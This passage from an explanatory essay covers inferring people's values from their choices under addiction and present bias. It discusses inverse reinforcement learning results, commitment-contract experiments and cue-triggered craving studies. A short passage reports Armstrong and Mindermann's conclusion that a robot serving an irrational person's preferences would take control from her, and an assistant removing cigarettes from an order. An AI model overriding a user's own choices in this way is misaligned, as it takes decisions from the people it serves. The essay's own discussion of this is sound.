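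These explanations are absurd, but they are also short. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function generates the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, such as an instruction to ignore the reward or a loop that finds the highest reward. All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation.

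We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose Dana is present-biased, and a cigarette has a long-run value of −4 to her. If we negate both her reward function and her planner, so that she pursues the reverse of her goals, her behavior stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. But under this explanation, the cigarette is worth +4 to her, and her mistake is planning on Monday to abstain.

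These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which simple operations like reversing a sign take little code. Without this assumption, someone could invent a language that encodes the correct explanation as two zeros. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity fails to exclude the degenerate explanations whether or not the conjecture is true, and it favors them if the conjecture is true.

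Other ways of measuring complexity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time and limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, but none of these changes rules out the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs but still allow mixtures of them.

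### What a normative assumption adds

The analyst needs a *normative assumption*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for a premise that can't come from observation alone. Such a premise concerns which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational planning. Economists make one when they assume that people choose rationally and so treat choices as revealing preferences. People also make such assumptions about each other every day. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people's frequent agreement about who is acting irrationally implies that they share some of these assumptions.

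Assuming that the plans Dana makes a day ahead reflect her utility better than the choices she makes with a cigarette in reach favors the value of −4. Assuming that only choices with immediate consequences count, because plans are easy to make, favors +1. The record supports neither assumption over the other. There can still be reasons to prefer one, such as evidence that she misjudges the harm in the evening but not on the day before.

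A system that makes a wrong normative assumption can wrongfully override a person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system *overrides* a reward function when it puts the person in a situation where her behavior serves that function badly, as a manipulative advertisement might. Their definition has no neutral baseline, so failing to make her perfectly rational also counts as an override. They reach the uncomfortable conclusion that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. They also acknowledge that their formalism doesn't capture self-determination, which Omar could appeal to if his assistant removed the pack from his order.

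### Inference within a limited family of people

An analyst can learn a lot from a person's choices by assuming only that the person fits some model in a limited family. Evans and colleagues consider simulated people who choose by softmax and may discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward $d$ steps away is worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. These people may be naive or sophisticated about their own inconsistency, and may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open. Evans and colleagues use *joint inference*, estimating a person's utilities, discounting, noise level, beliefs and type all at once.

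Alice and Beth walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut store. When she gets close to the store, she is tempted and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the cafe. The model infers from Alice's path that she is either naive or very erratic. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut store, because she headed for it, but not so much more that she could walk past the donuts.

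In Evans and colleagues' main test, the same person eats at the donut store in two episodes and takes the long route to the cafe in a third. Counting her visits would suggest that she prefers donuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and a higher one if the analyst assumes from the start that very erratic behavior is less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and can explain the long route only as noise.

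Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 percent) also inferred a preference for the cafe. A split of 27 to 23 is weak evidence of agreement. They report a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 7 points, but by the usual formula 7 points is only one standard error, so the interval should be about twice as wide. The 0.59 is also modest. Still, the test shows that a reasonable model can favor the option that someone chooses less often.

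Two further experiments show how much an observer's explanation of a choice depends on what they already believe. In one, 120 people first saw the person go to the cafe twice, then rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her later route. In the other, 71 people saw only one route and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the person didn't know about a closer donut store, or liked the farther one better.

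The inference works because Evans and colleagues restricted the family of agents in advance. It includes no one who ignores her utilities or pursues their reverse, which rules out the degenerate explanations. It also leaves out people with temptation preferences and people who switch into a hot mode. Omitting temptation preferences may not matter much here, since someone who finds resisting donuts tiring would also take the long route and prefer the cafe in advance. Omitting the hot mode matters more, because eating a donut in that mode would not be evidence of liking donuts.

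Dana's purchase record also lacks the most useful kind of episode. It contains hundreds of purchases but no case where Dana went out of the way to avoid temptation.

### Separating impatience from pleasure

Restricting the family to people with present bias still leaves some questions open. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what unlimited data would reveal about a person when the analyst already knows how they discount. A utility is *partially identifiable* when the data narrow it to a set of candidates but can't single one out.

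They begin with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after that. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its full worth. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = +1$$

Once she has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she would rather go home. A *resolute* person follows her original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and doesn't use it, and a sophisticated person never buys it. All three have the same utilities and the same discounting, so someone who never joins a gym may value fitness as much as someone who exercises at one.

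Skalse and Abate then prove that, in almost any environment where episodes eventually end, an analyst can't work out from such a person's behavior what she would choose if she discounted differently. More precisely, suppose the analyst wants to apply discounting that gives the next step a different weight, relative to the present, than the person's own discounting does. Then for every utility function, another one produces exactly the same behavior under her discounting but different behavior under the analyst's.

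This matters for the long-run criterion, which values Dana's cigarettes by replacing her $\beta$ of 0.5 with 1. So far the analyst has known that the later harm $h$ is 10. Medical research can estimate how many years smoking takes off her life, but not how much she minds losing them. If $h$ is unknown, the evenings reveal at most the value of $b - 0.5h$, which is +1. All of these combinations fit:

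| Pleasure $b$ | Later harm $h$ | Value tonight, $b - 0.5h$ | Long-run value, $b - h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | +1 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The long-run criterion recommends abstaining in the first two rows and smoking in the last, but the analyst can't determine which row is correct by observing more evenings.

A choice made a day ahead would help. Suppose it shows that Dana values tomorrow's cigarette at −2. Then $0.5(b - h) = -2$, and combining this with the +1 from the evenings gives $b = 6$ and $h = 10$. If $\beta$ is also unknown, the two observations no longer determine $b$ and $h$. They imply a long-run value of −2.5 if $\beta = 0.8$ and −8 if $\beta = 0.25$. The long-run value is negative in every case, but its size remains uncertain.

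Even this calculation assumes that planning has no value of its own. If Dana enjoys sounding determined on Mondays, her plan is weaker evidence of how she values Tuesday's cigarette.

Economists face a related problem when they estimate *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which a person repeatedly picks from a few actions while taking the future into account. These models usually assume exponential discounting. The unknowns are the person's rewards, her discount factor and her beliefs about what each action leads to, and Rawat and Rust show that the data cannot determine them all. By their count, a model of a smoker with two states (craving and not craving) and two actions (smoking and abstaining) has eleven unknown numbers, while her behavior supplies two, the probability that she smokes in each state.

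To close the gap, economists add assumptions. They often assume people's beliefs are accurate, which for Dana would mean she knows the true risks. They may also treat the discount factor as known. Or they may choose an *anchor action*, whose reward they treat as known in every state, and measure other rewards against it.

Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of anchor is far from harmless, and addiction shows why. In the earlier example of rational addiction, years of smoking lowered the value of Dana's evenings without a cigarette from 0 to −10, and the value of her evenings with one from 4 to 2. Leaving later effects aside, an analyst who chose the obvious anchor and fixed the value of abstaining at zero would conclude that smoking evenings had risen in value from 4 to 12. The analyst's model would fit Dana's choices perfectly, but the analyst would have mistaken her misery without cigarettes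 for growing enjoyment of them.

Rawat and Rust point out that setting each action's reward equal to the logarithm of its probability fits any behavior perfectly. This estimate resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pair in which a person wants whatever she does.

Observing choices in different circumstances provides more information. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that an analyst can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by observing them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. They also cite proofs that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both rewards and discount factors. An analyst can also identify the discount factor if the person's beliefs are accurate and their rewards meet certain restrictions. Intuitively, if something changes the later consequences of smoking without changing tonight's pleasure, a person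 who reacts to it tonight must care about the future.

An announced price rise is an event of this kind. If Dana cuts down months before a tax takes effect, she is taking the future into account, but she isn't necessarily a rational addict. Smoking less now reduces her consumption stock, which makes it easier to smoke less when cigarettes are expensive. A present-biased smoker, as in Gruber and Koszegi's model, has the same reason to cut down, though she gives it less weight. A smoker in cold mode also has this reason if she expects cues to make her smoke later, when cigarettes cost more.

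### Learning about biases from other tasks

Researchers can also restrict the observation model by studying people on tasks where their goals are already known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) does this for limited attention, using simulated drivers. Reaching the destination earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. Ice makes the car slip sideways with a probability of 0.4. Each driver plans as though the road held only the objects she attends to. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one icy patch and avoids the next, while one with a strong tendency crosses both and risks a crash.

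Banerjee and colleagues can interpret crossing the ice as inattention because they know the point values. An observer who didn't know the values could just as well conclude that the driver doesn't mind crashing. Smoking is ambiguous in the same way, since a smoker may be overlooking the harm or may not care about it.

Using 125 trips from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, Banerjee and colleagues estimated the tendency to ignore cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars. Parked cars are so dangerous that drivers usually attend to them whatever their bias, which makes the bias hard to infer from their behavior.

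In the model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, people choose better as they gain experience, which is another restriction on the observation model. Applied to Dana, it would perversely make her thousandth cigarette better evidence of her goals than her first.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards from behavior, using examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind them, without specifying an observation model. They prove that with enough data the predictions become as good as the behavior allows, under conditions including that the behavior in training and in later use comes from the same distribution.

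Their experiments used simulated robot arms instead of people. In one, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and place it at a target, but the demonstrations showed it only reaching toward the target. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, on a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal. Training on the true rewards gave 0.90, and methods that imitated the demonstrations scored zero or less. Systematic errors did less damage than random ones. If the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, the network could learn to correct for it.

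Schwarzer and colleagues would need examples of smokers whose true utilities somebody already knew to use this approach on Dana. Researchers could instead measure people's biases in games played for money, where the payoffs are known, but they would have to assume that people have the same biases about cigarettes.

The network also could not distinguish between smokers who behave identically, because it learns to predict the average reward of everyone who behaves that way. Suppose the training examples contained three rational addicts, who value a cigarette at +1, for every present-biased smoker, who values it at −4 in the long run. The network would predict $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-4) = -0.25$ for Dana's record, which is wrong for both types of smoker.

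## Choices that restrict later choices

A *commitment choice* is one a person makes now to restrict or penalize their own later choices. It can show how Dana ranks tomorrow's cigarette when she considers it today, which a record of her evening purchases doesn't show. Suppose her shop offers on Monday to block her cigarette orders until Wednesday for a fee, and she has no other way to get a pack.

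A rational addict would never pay the fee. If she wants the cigarette, giving it up makes her worse off, and if she doesn't, she can abstain for free. Omar, who plans to smoke anyway, would also refuse. Paying to lose an option is therefore evidence against the plain rational model.

With the numbers used earlier, a naive present-biased smoker also won't pay, while a sophisticated one will pay up to 2 units. Dana will pay up to 4 units if she has temptation preferences. If cues trigger her smoking, she will pay up to 7.8, which is her expected loss from an evening with friends.

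Many real commitment contracts leave the option available but penalize it. Suppose Dana can sign up to lose 3 units the day after any cigarette. If she is present-biased, smoking on Tuesday is then worth $6 - 0.5 \times 13 = -0.5$ to her, so she will abstain. If she is also sophisticated, she foresees this and signs on Monday. If she has temptation preferences, she refuses, because the penalty works like the tax discussed earlier and she still has to resist. She also refuses if cues trigger her smoking. In the cold mode she already manages her evenings as well as she can, so the penalty would only increase her loss from each mistake. She would stay at home to avoid it, and her expected loss would rise from 7.8 to 9.3.

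| Theory | Most she would pay on Monday for the block | Response to the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Nothing | Refuses |
| Naive present bias | Nothing | Indifferent, since she expects never to pay it |
| Sophisticated present bias | 2 | Accepts |
| Temptation preferences | 4 | Refuses |
| Hot mode | 7.8 | Refuses |

The last two refusals depend on the simplest versions of those theories. A penalty might also weaken the temptation itself, or remind her of the harm just when a cue appears, like the counter-cues that Bernheim and Rangel favor.

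### Deposits, rewards and payments for sobriety

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a penalty contract on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank staff approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account. Clients deposited at least 50 pesos (about one dollar) and could add money for six months but not withdraw any. They then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, the bank returned their balance without interest. If they failed or missed the test, the money went to charity.

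Of the 781 smokers, 83 (11 percent) signed. Their average balance reached about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. In a surprise test after a year, when nobody still had money at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The control group's pass rate was 9 to 15 percent. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who didn't take the test.

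A rational addict who meant to go on smoking seems to have had little reason to sign, but someone who was about to quit anyway gave up only a little interest. About 74 percent of signers expected to quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of those who declined, yet 54 of the 83 signers failed the six-month test. That looks more like partial naivety than full sophistication. One successful client told an interviewer that he had first signed up to save for medicine for his wife, who had cancer. Giné and colleagues also found that signers were more likely to avoid situations that made them want to smoke (66 percent compared with 51), as people who manage their cues would, but the link weakened when the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

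A deposit can also come with a subsidy. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) enrolled 2,538 CVS Caremark employees and their relatives and friends, all of whom had expressed interest in ways to stop smoking. Some could earn rewards of about $800 for quitting. Others had to deposit $150 of their own money, which they would get back along with $650 in rewards if they quit. A control group received only the usual information and aids.

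Ninety percent of the people offered rewards accepted them, compared with 13.7 percent of those offered deposits. Because so few people accepted deposits, the six-month quit rate among everyone assigned to deposit programs was lower than among everyone assigned to rewards (10.2 percent against 15.7 percent). The rate for usual care was 6.0 percent. Those who did accept deposits may have been unusually determined, so Halpern and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate the programs' effects on people willing to accept either one. In that group, deposits raised the quit rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did (95 percent confidence interval, 3.1 to 22.8).

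Accepting a reward is no evidence of a self-control problem, because the smoker can't lose by it. Accepting a deposit contract is only slightly better evidence. If we treat the contract as all or nothing, a smoker gains \$650 by quitting and loses \$150 by failing, so anyone with a better than 19 percent chance of quitting makes money on average by signing. A confident smoker with no wish to restrain herself could therefore sign for the money.

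Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, removed that motive by making commitment costly. In a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, a majority gave up substantial payments to receive incentives to stay sober. This is hard to reconcile with the plain rational model, which implies that a driver should take the unconditional money and stay sober if he wants to. Drivers randomly assigned sobriety incentives drank less during the day and saved 50 percent more, but their overall drinking did not change. An analyst could infer from the drivers' choices that many wanted sober working days, but not that they wanted to drink less overall.

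### Why refusal proves little

In the Philippine experiment, 73 percent of the smokers who received the offer said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, but only 11 percent signed. Those who wanted to stop but didn't sign may still have been sincere. A naive smoker who fully intends to quit sees no need for a contract, and others may distrust the bank or have no money to spare. Inconvenience also matters, since take-up was 12 percent when the bank collected deposits every week and 4 percent when clients had to bring them to a branch.

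Even a sophisticated smoker may refuse to block her own later choices because she values flexibility. Suppose that on one evening in five something terrible happens, and a cigarette gives Dana 30 units of pleasure instead of 6. A day ahead, she weighs the pleasure and the harm equally, so by her own ranking blocking the cigarette leaves her 4 units better off on an ordinary evening and 20 units worse off on a terrible one. The expected gain from blocking is $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 20 = -0.8$, so she keeps the option, although she knows that she will also smoke on ordinary evenings and wishes she wouldn't.

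Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) show in *Who Chooses Commitment?* that modest uncertainty can keep people from wanting commitment. In one version of their model, the burden of going to the gym varies from day to day, with every value in a range equally likely. If the burden exceeds the long-run benefit at least 20 percent of the time, nobody who expects to have a $\beta$ of 0.8 or more wants any commitment.

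Greater self-knowledge can even make people less willing to commit. Carrera and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, who chose between a guaranteed \$80 and \$80 only if they went at least 12 times in four weeks. Before choosing, some members saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance. Their forecasts became more realistic, and they were 8 percentage points less likely to choose contracts to go more often. A member who realizes she will probably miss the target can see that the contract would probably lose her the \$80.

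### Commitments in opposite directions

About half of the members (49 percent) accepted the contract for 12 or more visits, which economists would usually read as a sign that many people know they have self-control problems. But Carrera and colleagues also offered the reverse contract, which paid the \$80 only for 11 visits or fewer. Depending on the target, 27 to 34 percent of members accepted a contract to go less, and nearly half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted its opposite.

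Someone who wants to exercise more has a reason to sign a contract for more visits, and someone whose workouts eat into her job might sign one for fewer visits. But a self-control problem doesn't explain signing both at the same target. Members who signed one were also more likely to sign the other, which suggests that some people misjudge what a contract is worth to them, like saying yes, or assume that an official-looking offer must be good for them. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, since only 3.5 percent failed an attention check, and members who expected to visit often correctly recognized that they were less likely to meet the "fewer visits" target.

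Errors of this kind don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. Suppose only 5 percent of people want a contract, and everyone picks the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Then 14 percent will accept, and about two thirds of them won't have wanted it. The smokers' take-up of 11 percent could in principle have arisen this way. But that is less likely because 80 percent of those who accepted added money after the first deposit, though the collector's weekly visits may have put some pressure on them.

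The size of a contract's effect also doesn't show who wanted it. When the researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random, attendance rose by 3.5 visits among members who had asked for it and by 4.0 among those who had not.

### Price, repetition and opposite offers

Charging for a commitment should discourage people who accept it only out of politeness. In the studies of penalty contracts that Carrera and colleagues collected, average take-up was 22 percent when people risked their own money and 47 percent when the researchers supplied it. They also report that demand for restrictions fell sharply at a small price in an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, but not in Schilbach's experiment in Chennai. Schilbach's result is therefore stronger evidence than the take-up of a free contract. It isn't conclusive, because people who badly misjudge a contract's value may also pay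 too much for it.

Repeating the offer helps rule out independent mistakes. A smoker who doesn't want a contract and errs 10 percent of the time would accept three offers in a row only once in a thousand. But repetition doesn't rule out a motive that is present every time. If she signs to please her sister or to show her friends that she is serious, she will sign all three times.

Offering Dana the opposite contract would reveal that kind of agreeableness. If she signs a contract that penalizes smoking but rejects one that penalizes abstaining, she isn't saying yes to everything. But this test helped little in the gym experiment, where members who accepted only the contract for more visits showed no stronger desire to change their behavior, on a separate measure, than other members did.

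That measure uses amounts of money instead of yes-or-no answers. Members expected to make about 12.9 visits if they earned \$1 for each, so the reward should have been worth about \$12.90 to them. On average, they were willing to give up \$18.30 for it. The extra \$5.40 suggests that they valued the reward partly for its influence on their own behavior. Some of this premium may again reflect a wish to say yes, but a smaller premium remained when the researchers looked only at increases in a reward that was already positive.

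People can state too little as well as too much, so their errors tend to average out across a large group, but not for one person. About a third of the individual premiums were negative, as if those members would have paid to exercise less. An assistant trying to learn what Dana wants has only Dana's answers, so it can't rely on averaging to remove the errors.

### When people break their commitments

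A partly naive smoker may sign a contract that is too weak to stop her. Suppose that Dana's $\beta$ is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.55. On Monday she expects that smoking on Tuesday will be worth $6 - 0.55 \times 10 = +0.5$, so she sees a need for commitment. She signs up for a penalty of 1 unit, which by her forecast is just enough:

$$6 - 0.55 \times 11 = -0.05$$

On Tuesday, the cigarette is actually worth $6 - 0.5 \times 11 = +0.5$ to her. She smokes and, by the long-run criterion, loses 5 units instead of the 4 she would have lost without the contract.

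*When Commitment Fails* (2019), by Anett John, describes a similar pattern in saving. A bank's low-income clients chose their own installment plans and penalties for missing a payment. The offer raised average savings considerably, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low. In the gym experiment, 35 percent of those who took the 12-visit contract missed the target. Carrera and colleagues estimate that participants had an average $\beta$ of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84, and calculate that signing cost the average taker about \$19 by the long-run criterion. An assistant that tries to learn what people value by offering commitments to everyone who seems to want them can therefore harm some of them.

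A broken contract doesn't prove that Dana wanted to smoke all along. Smoking despite the penalty raises the lower bound on her pleasure to 5.5 (from 5) under present bias and to 11 under rational addiction. But her true pleasure of 6 satisfies the present-bias bound, and her long-run value for the cigarette is still −4. If she smoked in hot mode, we can't infer anything about her pleasure from the broken contract.

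### Resisted temptation

Present bias and temptation preferences both predict that Dana will pay for the block, and the amount she offers doesn't show which theory is right. She offers at most 2 under present bias and at most 4 under temptation preferences, but the limits differ only because the fee is due on Monday. If she can pay later, present bias makes her discount the fee as much as the other consequences, and she will offer up to 4 under either theory.

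The theories make different predictions about smokers who resist. Suppose a smoker has a pack in her drawer that she is certain never to open. If she is present-biased, with a pleasure of 4 and a $\beta$ of 0.5, smoking is worth $4 - 5 = -1$ on any evening. She would pay nothing to have the pack removed, because removing it would change nothing. If she instead has temptation preferences, with the earlier temptation of 3, she would pay 3 units to avoid the effort of resisting.

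An analyst can use this test only if they know the smoker is certain she won't give in, because a present-biased smoker who sees a one in ten chance of giving in will also pay something to restrict her choices. People's rankings of menus may also fit neither theory. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Séverine Toussaert (2019) in which only a third of participants were fully consistent with any model of time inconsistency or costly self-control.

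For an assistant, the difference between present bias and temptation preferences matters most with users who never give in. Showing such a user a cigarette offer she always declines does her no harm if she is present-biased, but makes her worse off each time if she has temptation preferences.

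## Choices with and without drug cues

Dana's choices may also depend on where she is. Suppose she buys a cigarette from a friend at a bar for 50 cents but refuses the same offer from a colleague at the office. The bar is full of cues that she associates with smoking, such as drinks, music and people. An analyst who ignored these cues would conclude that she is indifferent between smoking and abstaining. Pennesi (2020) points out in *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* that this conclusion can be wrong if cues affect what people choose.

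On one reading, Dana chooses correctly in both places. Laibson (2001), in *A Cue-Theory of Consumption*, proposes that when a cue and a good repeatedly occur together, the cue comes to raise the good's *marginal utility*, the extra benefit of consuming one more unit. The person is rational throughout, but her preferences can change from moment to moment.

On the other reading, the cue triggers a mistake by putting her into the hot mode that Bernheim and Rangel describe. They trace the mistake to *characterization failure*, in which a person chooses badly because she hasn't considered some option or consequence. The brain learns shortcuts from experience. For example, the smell of a barbecue can turn someone's thoughts to food. These shortcuts usually save effort, but Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive substances train the brain to focus on the wrong action.

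Suppose that a cigarette at the office would give Dana 8 units of pleasure and do her 10 units of later harm, and that she has no present bias. The two readings then differ only about the bar:

| At the bar | The cue raises the value of smoking | The cue triggers a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure from a cigarette | 12 | 8 |
| Net value of a cigarette | +2 | −2 |
| Effect of removing it | Loses 2 | Gains 2 |
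| Response to a price rise worth 3 units | Abstains | Smokes anyway |

Both readings predict that she smokes at the bar and refuses cigarettes at the office, so seeing her do this a hundred times would not show which choice reveals her values.

Her behavior might also have nothing to do with cues. Acuff, Soltis and Murphy (2020), in *Using Demand Curves to Quantify the Reinforcing Value*, report that people's demand for alcohol is higher in a scenario with peers than in a solitary one. If Dana likes smoking with friends and dislikes smoking alone outside the office, the choice she faces in each place is about a different experience. Experiments can remove this problem by changing the cue while keeping the setting the same.

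### What cues do to demand

Researchers often measure the value of a drug with a *purchase task*, in which people say how much they would buy at each of several prices. In *Behavioral Economic Analysis of Withdrawal- and Cue-Elicited Craving for Tobacco*, MacKillop, Brown and colleagues (2012) had 33 nicotine-dependent adults choose between money and cigarettes they could smoke over the next two hours. Over two sessions, each participant made these choices after one hour and after 12 hours without smoking, and after both neutral and tobacco cues.

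Going twelve hours without smoking and seeing tobacco cues both increased craving. Abstinence raised the highest price participants would accept, while the cues made them less sensitive to price, so they cut back less as cigarettes became more expensive. Laibson's model can account for the effect of the cues, because a cigarette that is worth more remains worth buying at higher prices. The result counts against a strict hot mode, which would eliminate price sensitivity instead of reducing it. But it doesn't rule out a hot mode that only some participants entered. If the cues made half the participants ignore the price and didn't affect the rest, the group's average sensitivity would also fall without reaching zero.

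Konova, Louie and Glimcher (2018) studied craving in more detail in *The computational form of craving is a selective multiplication of economic value*, using snacks instead of drugs. They asked 44 people to bid for 15 snacks from a $5 budget. The participants were not dieting and had not eaten for four hours. Under the auction rules, it was in their interest to bid what a snack was worth to them at that moment, and one bid was binding. Partway through, each participant spent three minutes with a Snickers bar, a bag of Cheetos or a can of Coke, smelling it and remembering the last time they had consumed it, without tasting it.

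Bids for that snack then rose by an average of \$0.66, or 38 percent. This implies a rise from about \$1.74 to \$2.40, still less than half the budget. The snack's median rank among the 15 rose from eighth to fourth, so many participants now preferred it to snacks they had ranked above it a few minutes earlier. Bids for the most similar other snack rose by \$0.26, while bids for the least similar one barely changed. This difference makes it less likely that participants were simply hungrier or trying to please the experimenters. The effect weakened over time, and Konova and colleagues estimate that it would have disappeared after about two hours.

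A second experiment, with 45 other people, tested how craving changes value. Participants bid for one, two, three, five or eight units of a snack, and the researchers fitted the curve

$$\text{bid} = \omega\, q^{\alpha}$$

where $q$ is the number of units, $\omega$ scales the value of every quantity in proportion, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly additional units lose value. After exposure $\omega$ rose and $\alpha$ did not change detectably. Craving therefore seemed to multiply the value of the snack, instead of adding a fixed amount to it or changing the shape of the curve. If a bar multiplied Dana's pleasure by the same 1.38, her 8 units would become about 11, which is just enough to outweigh the later harm. Multiplication would also make her want a larger pack, since it adds more to the value of twenty cigarettes than to the value of one.

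These people were healthy volunteers who wanted a snack. Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, used a similar method with 29 patients taking methadone for opioid addiction. Patients bid up to \$15 for food and consumer goods that reminded them of drugs to varying degrees, and rated their craving several times in each session. They did this shortly after a dose of methadone and, on another day, about 24 hours after a dose, when their craving was higher.

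Patients generally bid less for things that reminded them more of drugs, as we might expect from people in treatment, but this difference shrank when their craving was stronger. The regression estimates imply that moving from the bottom to the top of the craving scale would raise bids by about \$0.71 for items with no association with drugs and by about \$1.92 for items with the strongest association. The effect is therefore not limited to drug-related items, only larger for them, although Biernacki and colleagues describe it as selective. Patients weren't bidding for heroin itself, so the study provides only indirect evidence about how much they valued the drug.

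Biernacki and colleagues also found that the effect of craving on bids depended on an item's association with drugs, not on how desirable the patient generally found it. They suggest that craving in addiction may temporarily separate what people will pay for from what they find desirable. This somewhat supports the mistake reading. But patients had rated desirability on an earlier day, so a defender of Laibson's model could reply that the ratings don't measure what an item is worth to someone during a craving.

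### Soldiers who stopped after Vietnam

Bernheim and Rangel cite 1974 research by the sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues on American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War. After returning home, these veterans relapsed much less than other young men who were addicted in the same period. Bernheim and Rangel think a plausible explanation is that the veterans encountered fewer of the circumstances they associated with drug use. Treatment programs apply the same idea when they advise recovering addicts to move away, or at least to avoid the places where they used drugs.

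Becker and Murphy's theory suggests a different explanation, based on stress and the consumption stock. Suppose heroin did a soldier 10 units of later harm, and the stress of war raised its benefit from 5 units to 15. Using it was then worth +5 in Vietnam and −5 at home, so he could stop even without a change of cues. This explanation works only if his consumption stock had not grown enough to keep the benefit above 10 after the war.

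We could test the two explanations by looking at which veterans relapsed. If the stock matters most, relapse should be more common among men who had used more heroin. If cues matter most, relapse should depend on how closely a man's life at home resembled the circumstances in which he had used heroin, and men who had used it in their home towns before the war should be at particular risk.

The comparison is also weaker than a randomized experiment. When the soldiers came home, the price and availability of heroin probably changed along with the cues and the stress. Many of them might never have used heroin without the war, whereas the young men in the comparison group became addicted in ordinary life and may have been more prone to addiction. Even if cues explain the whole difference, Laibson's model predicts the same low relapse rate. The veterans' low relapse rate is therefore good evidence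 that heavy drug use in one setting doesn't necessarily reveal a lasting preference, but it doesn't show whether using heroin in Vietnam was a mistake.

### How to distinguish a higher value from a mistake

The most direct test of a strict hot mode is to measure price sensitivity during a craving. Evidence that drug users generally respond to prices isn't enough, because people in cold mode do too. The bidding experiments provide stronger evidence, since bids rose moderately instead of jumping to the limit. But someone who stops to consider a price may already have left the hot mode, so laboratory experiments could miss the moments when people act without thinking.

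Evidence against a strict hot mode also does not show that the cue raises the true benefit of smoking. A bid measures how much a person is willing to give up, and a cue could make her overestimate what she will get. Bernheim and Rangel's later account, in which fast forecasts of reward drive behavior, allows for this kind of gradual mistake. Dana might act at the bar as though a cigarette gave her 12 units of pleasure when it gave her only 8, and still stop buying if the price rose by 3.

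Reminders that contain no new information could reveal such a mistake. If Dana had already taken the harm fully into account, mentioning it should not change her choice. Bernheim and Rangel report that recovering addicts are less likely to use a drug if someone reminds them, during a strong craving, of consequences they already know about. They also point out that people who have been sober for years still go to Alcoholics Anonymous meetings, where they learn nothing new. However, their evidence that reminders work comes from descriptions of addicts' experiences, and a reminder may also act as a cue that makes smoking less pleasant.

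Researchers could run this test with *episodic future thinking*, in which people imagine specific events in their own future. In *Episodic Future Thinking about Smoking-Related Illness* (2022), smokers thought about events they had written down while stating how many cigarettes they would buy at 13 prices, from \$0 to \$64 per cigarette. Researchers could add tobacco cues to this procedure. If thinking about illness reduced demand much more after a tobacco cue than after a neutral one, the tobacco cue had probably been keeping smokers from thinking about illness.

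Experiments on self-control suggest that both readings may be partly right. In *Elevated alcohol consumption following alcohol cue exposure* (2017), researchers randomly assigned participants to an alcohol-cue group or a control group. The cue group drank more, partly because of stronger craving and partly because of weaker inhibitory control, the ability to stop oneself from acting. The stronger craving fits the reading that cues make people value drinking more, while the weaker control fits the reading that people drink more by mistake. But the researchers randomized only the cues, so the estimates of how much craving and inhibitory control contributed are less secure than the finding that cues increased drinking.

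Avoiding cues in advance can be rational, though it seems to favor the mistake reading because a rational person has no obvious reason to avoid something that makes a cigarette more enjoyable. Laibson includes the costly management of cues among the behaviors his model produces. A cue can raise the marginal utility of smoking by making it worse not to smoke. Suppose an evening without cues or cigarettes is worth 0 to Dana. At the bar, an evening without a cigarette might be worth −5 and an evening with one −3, after subtracting the later harm. She is right to smoke once she is there, because it leaves her 2 units better off, but she would have given up as much as 3 units to avoid the cue.

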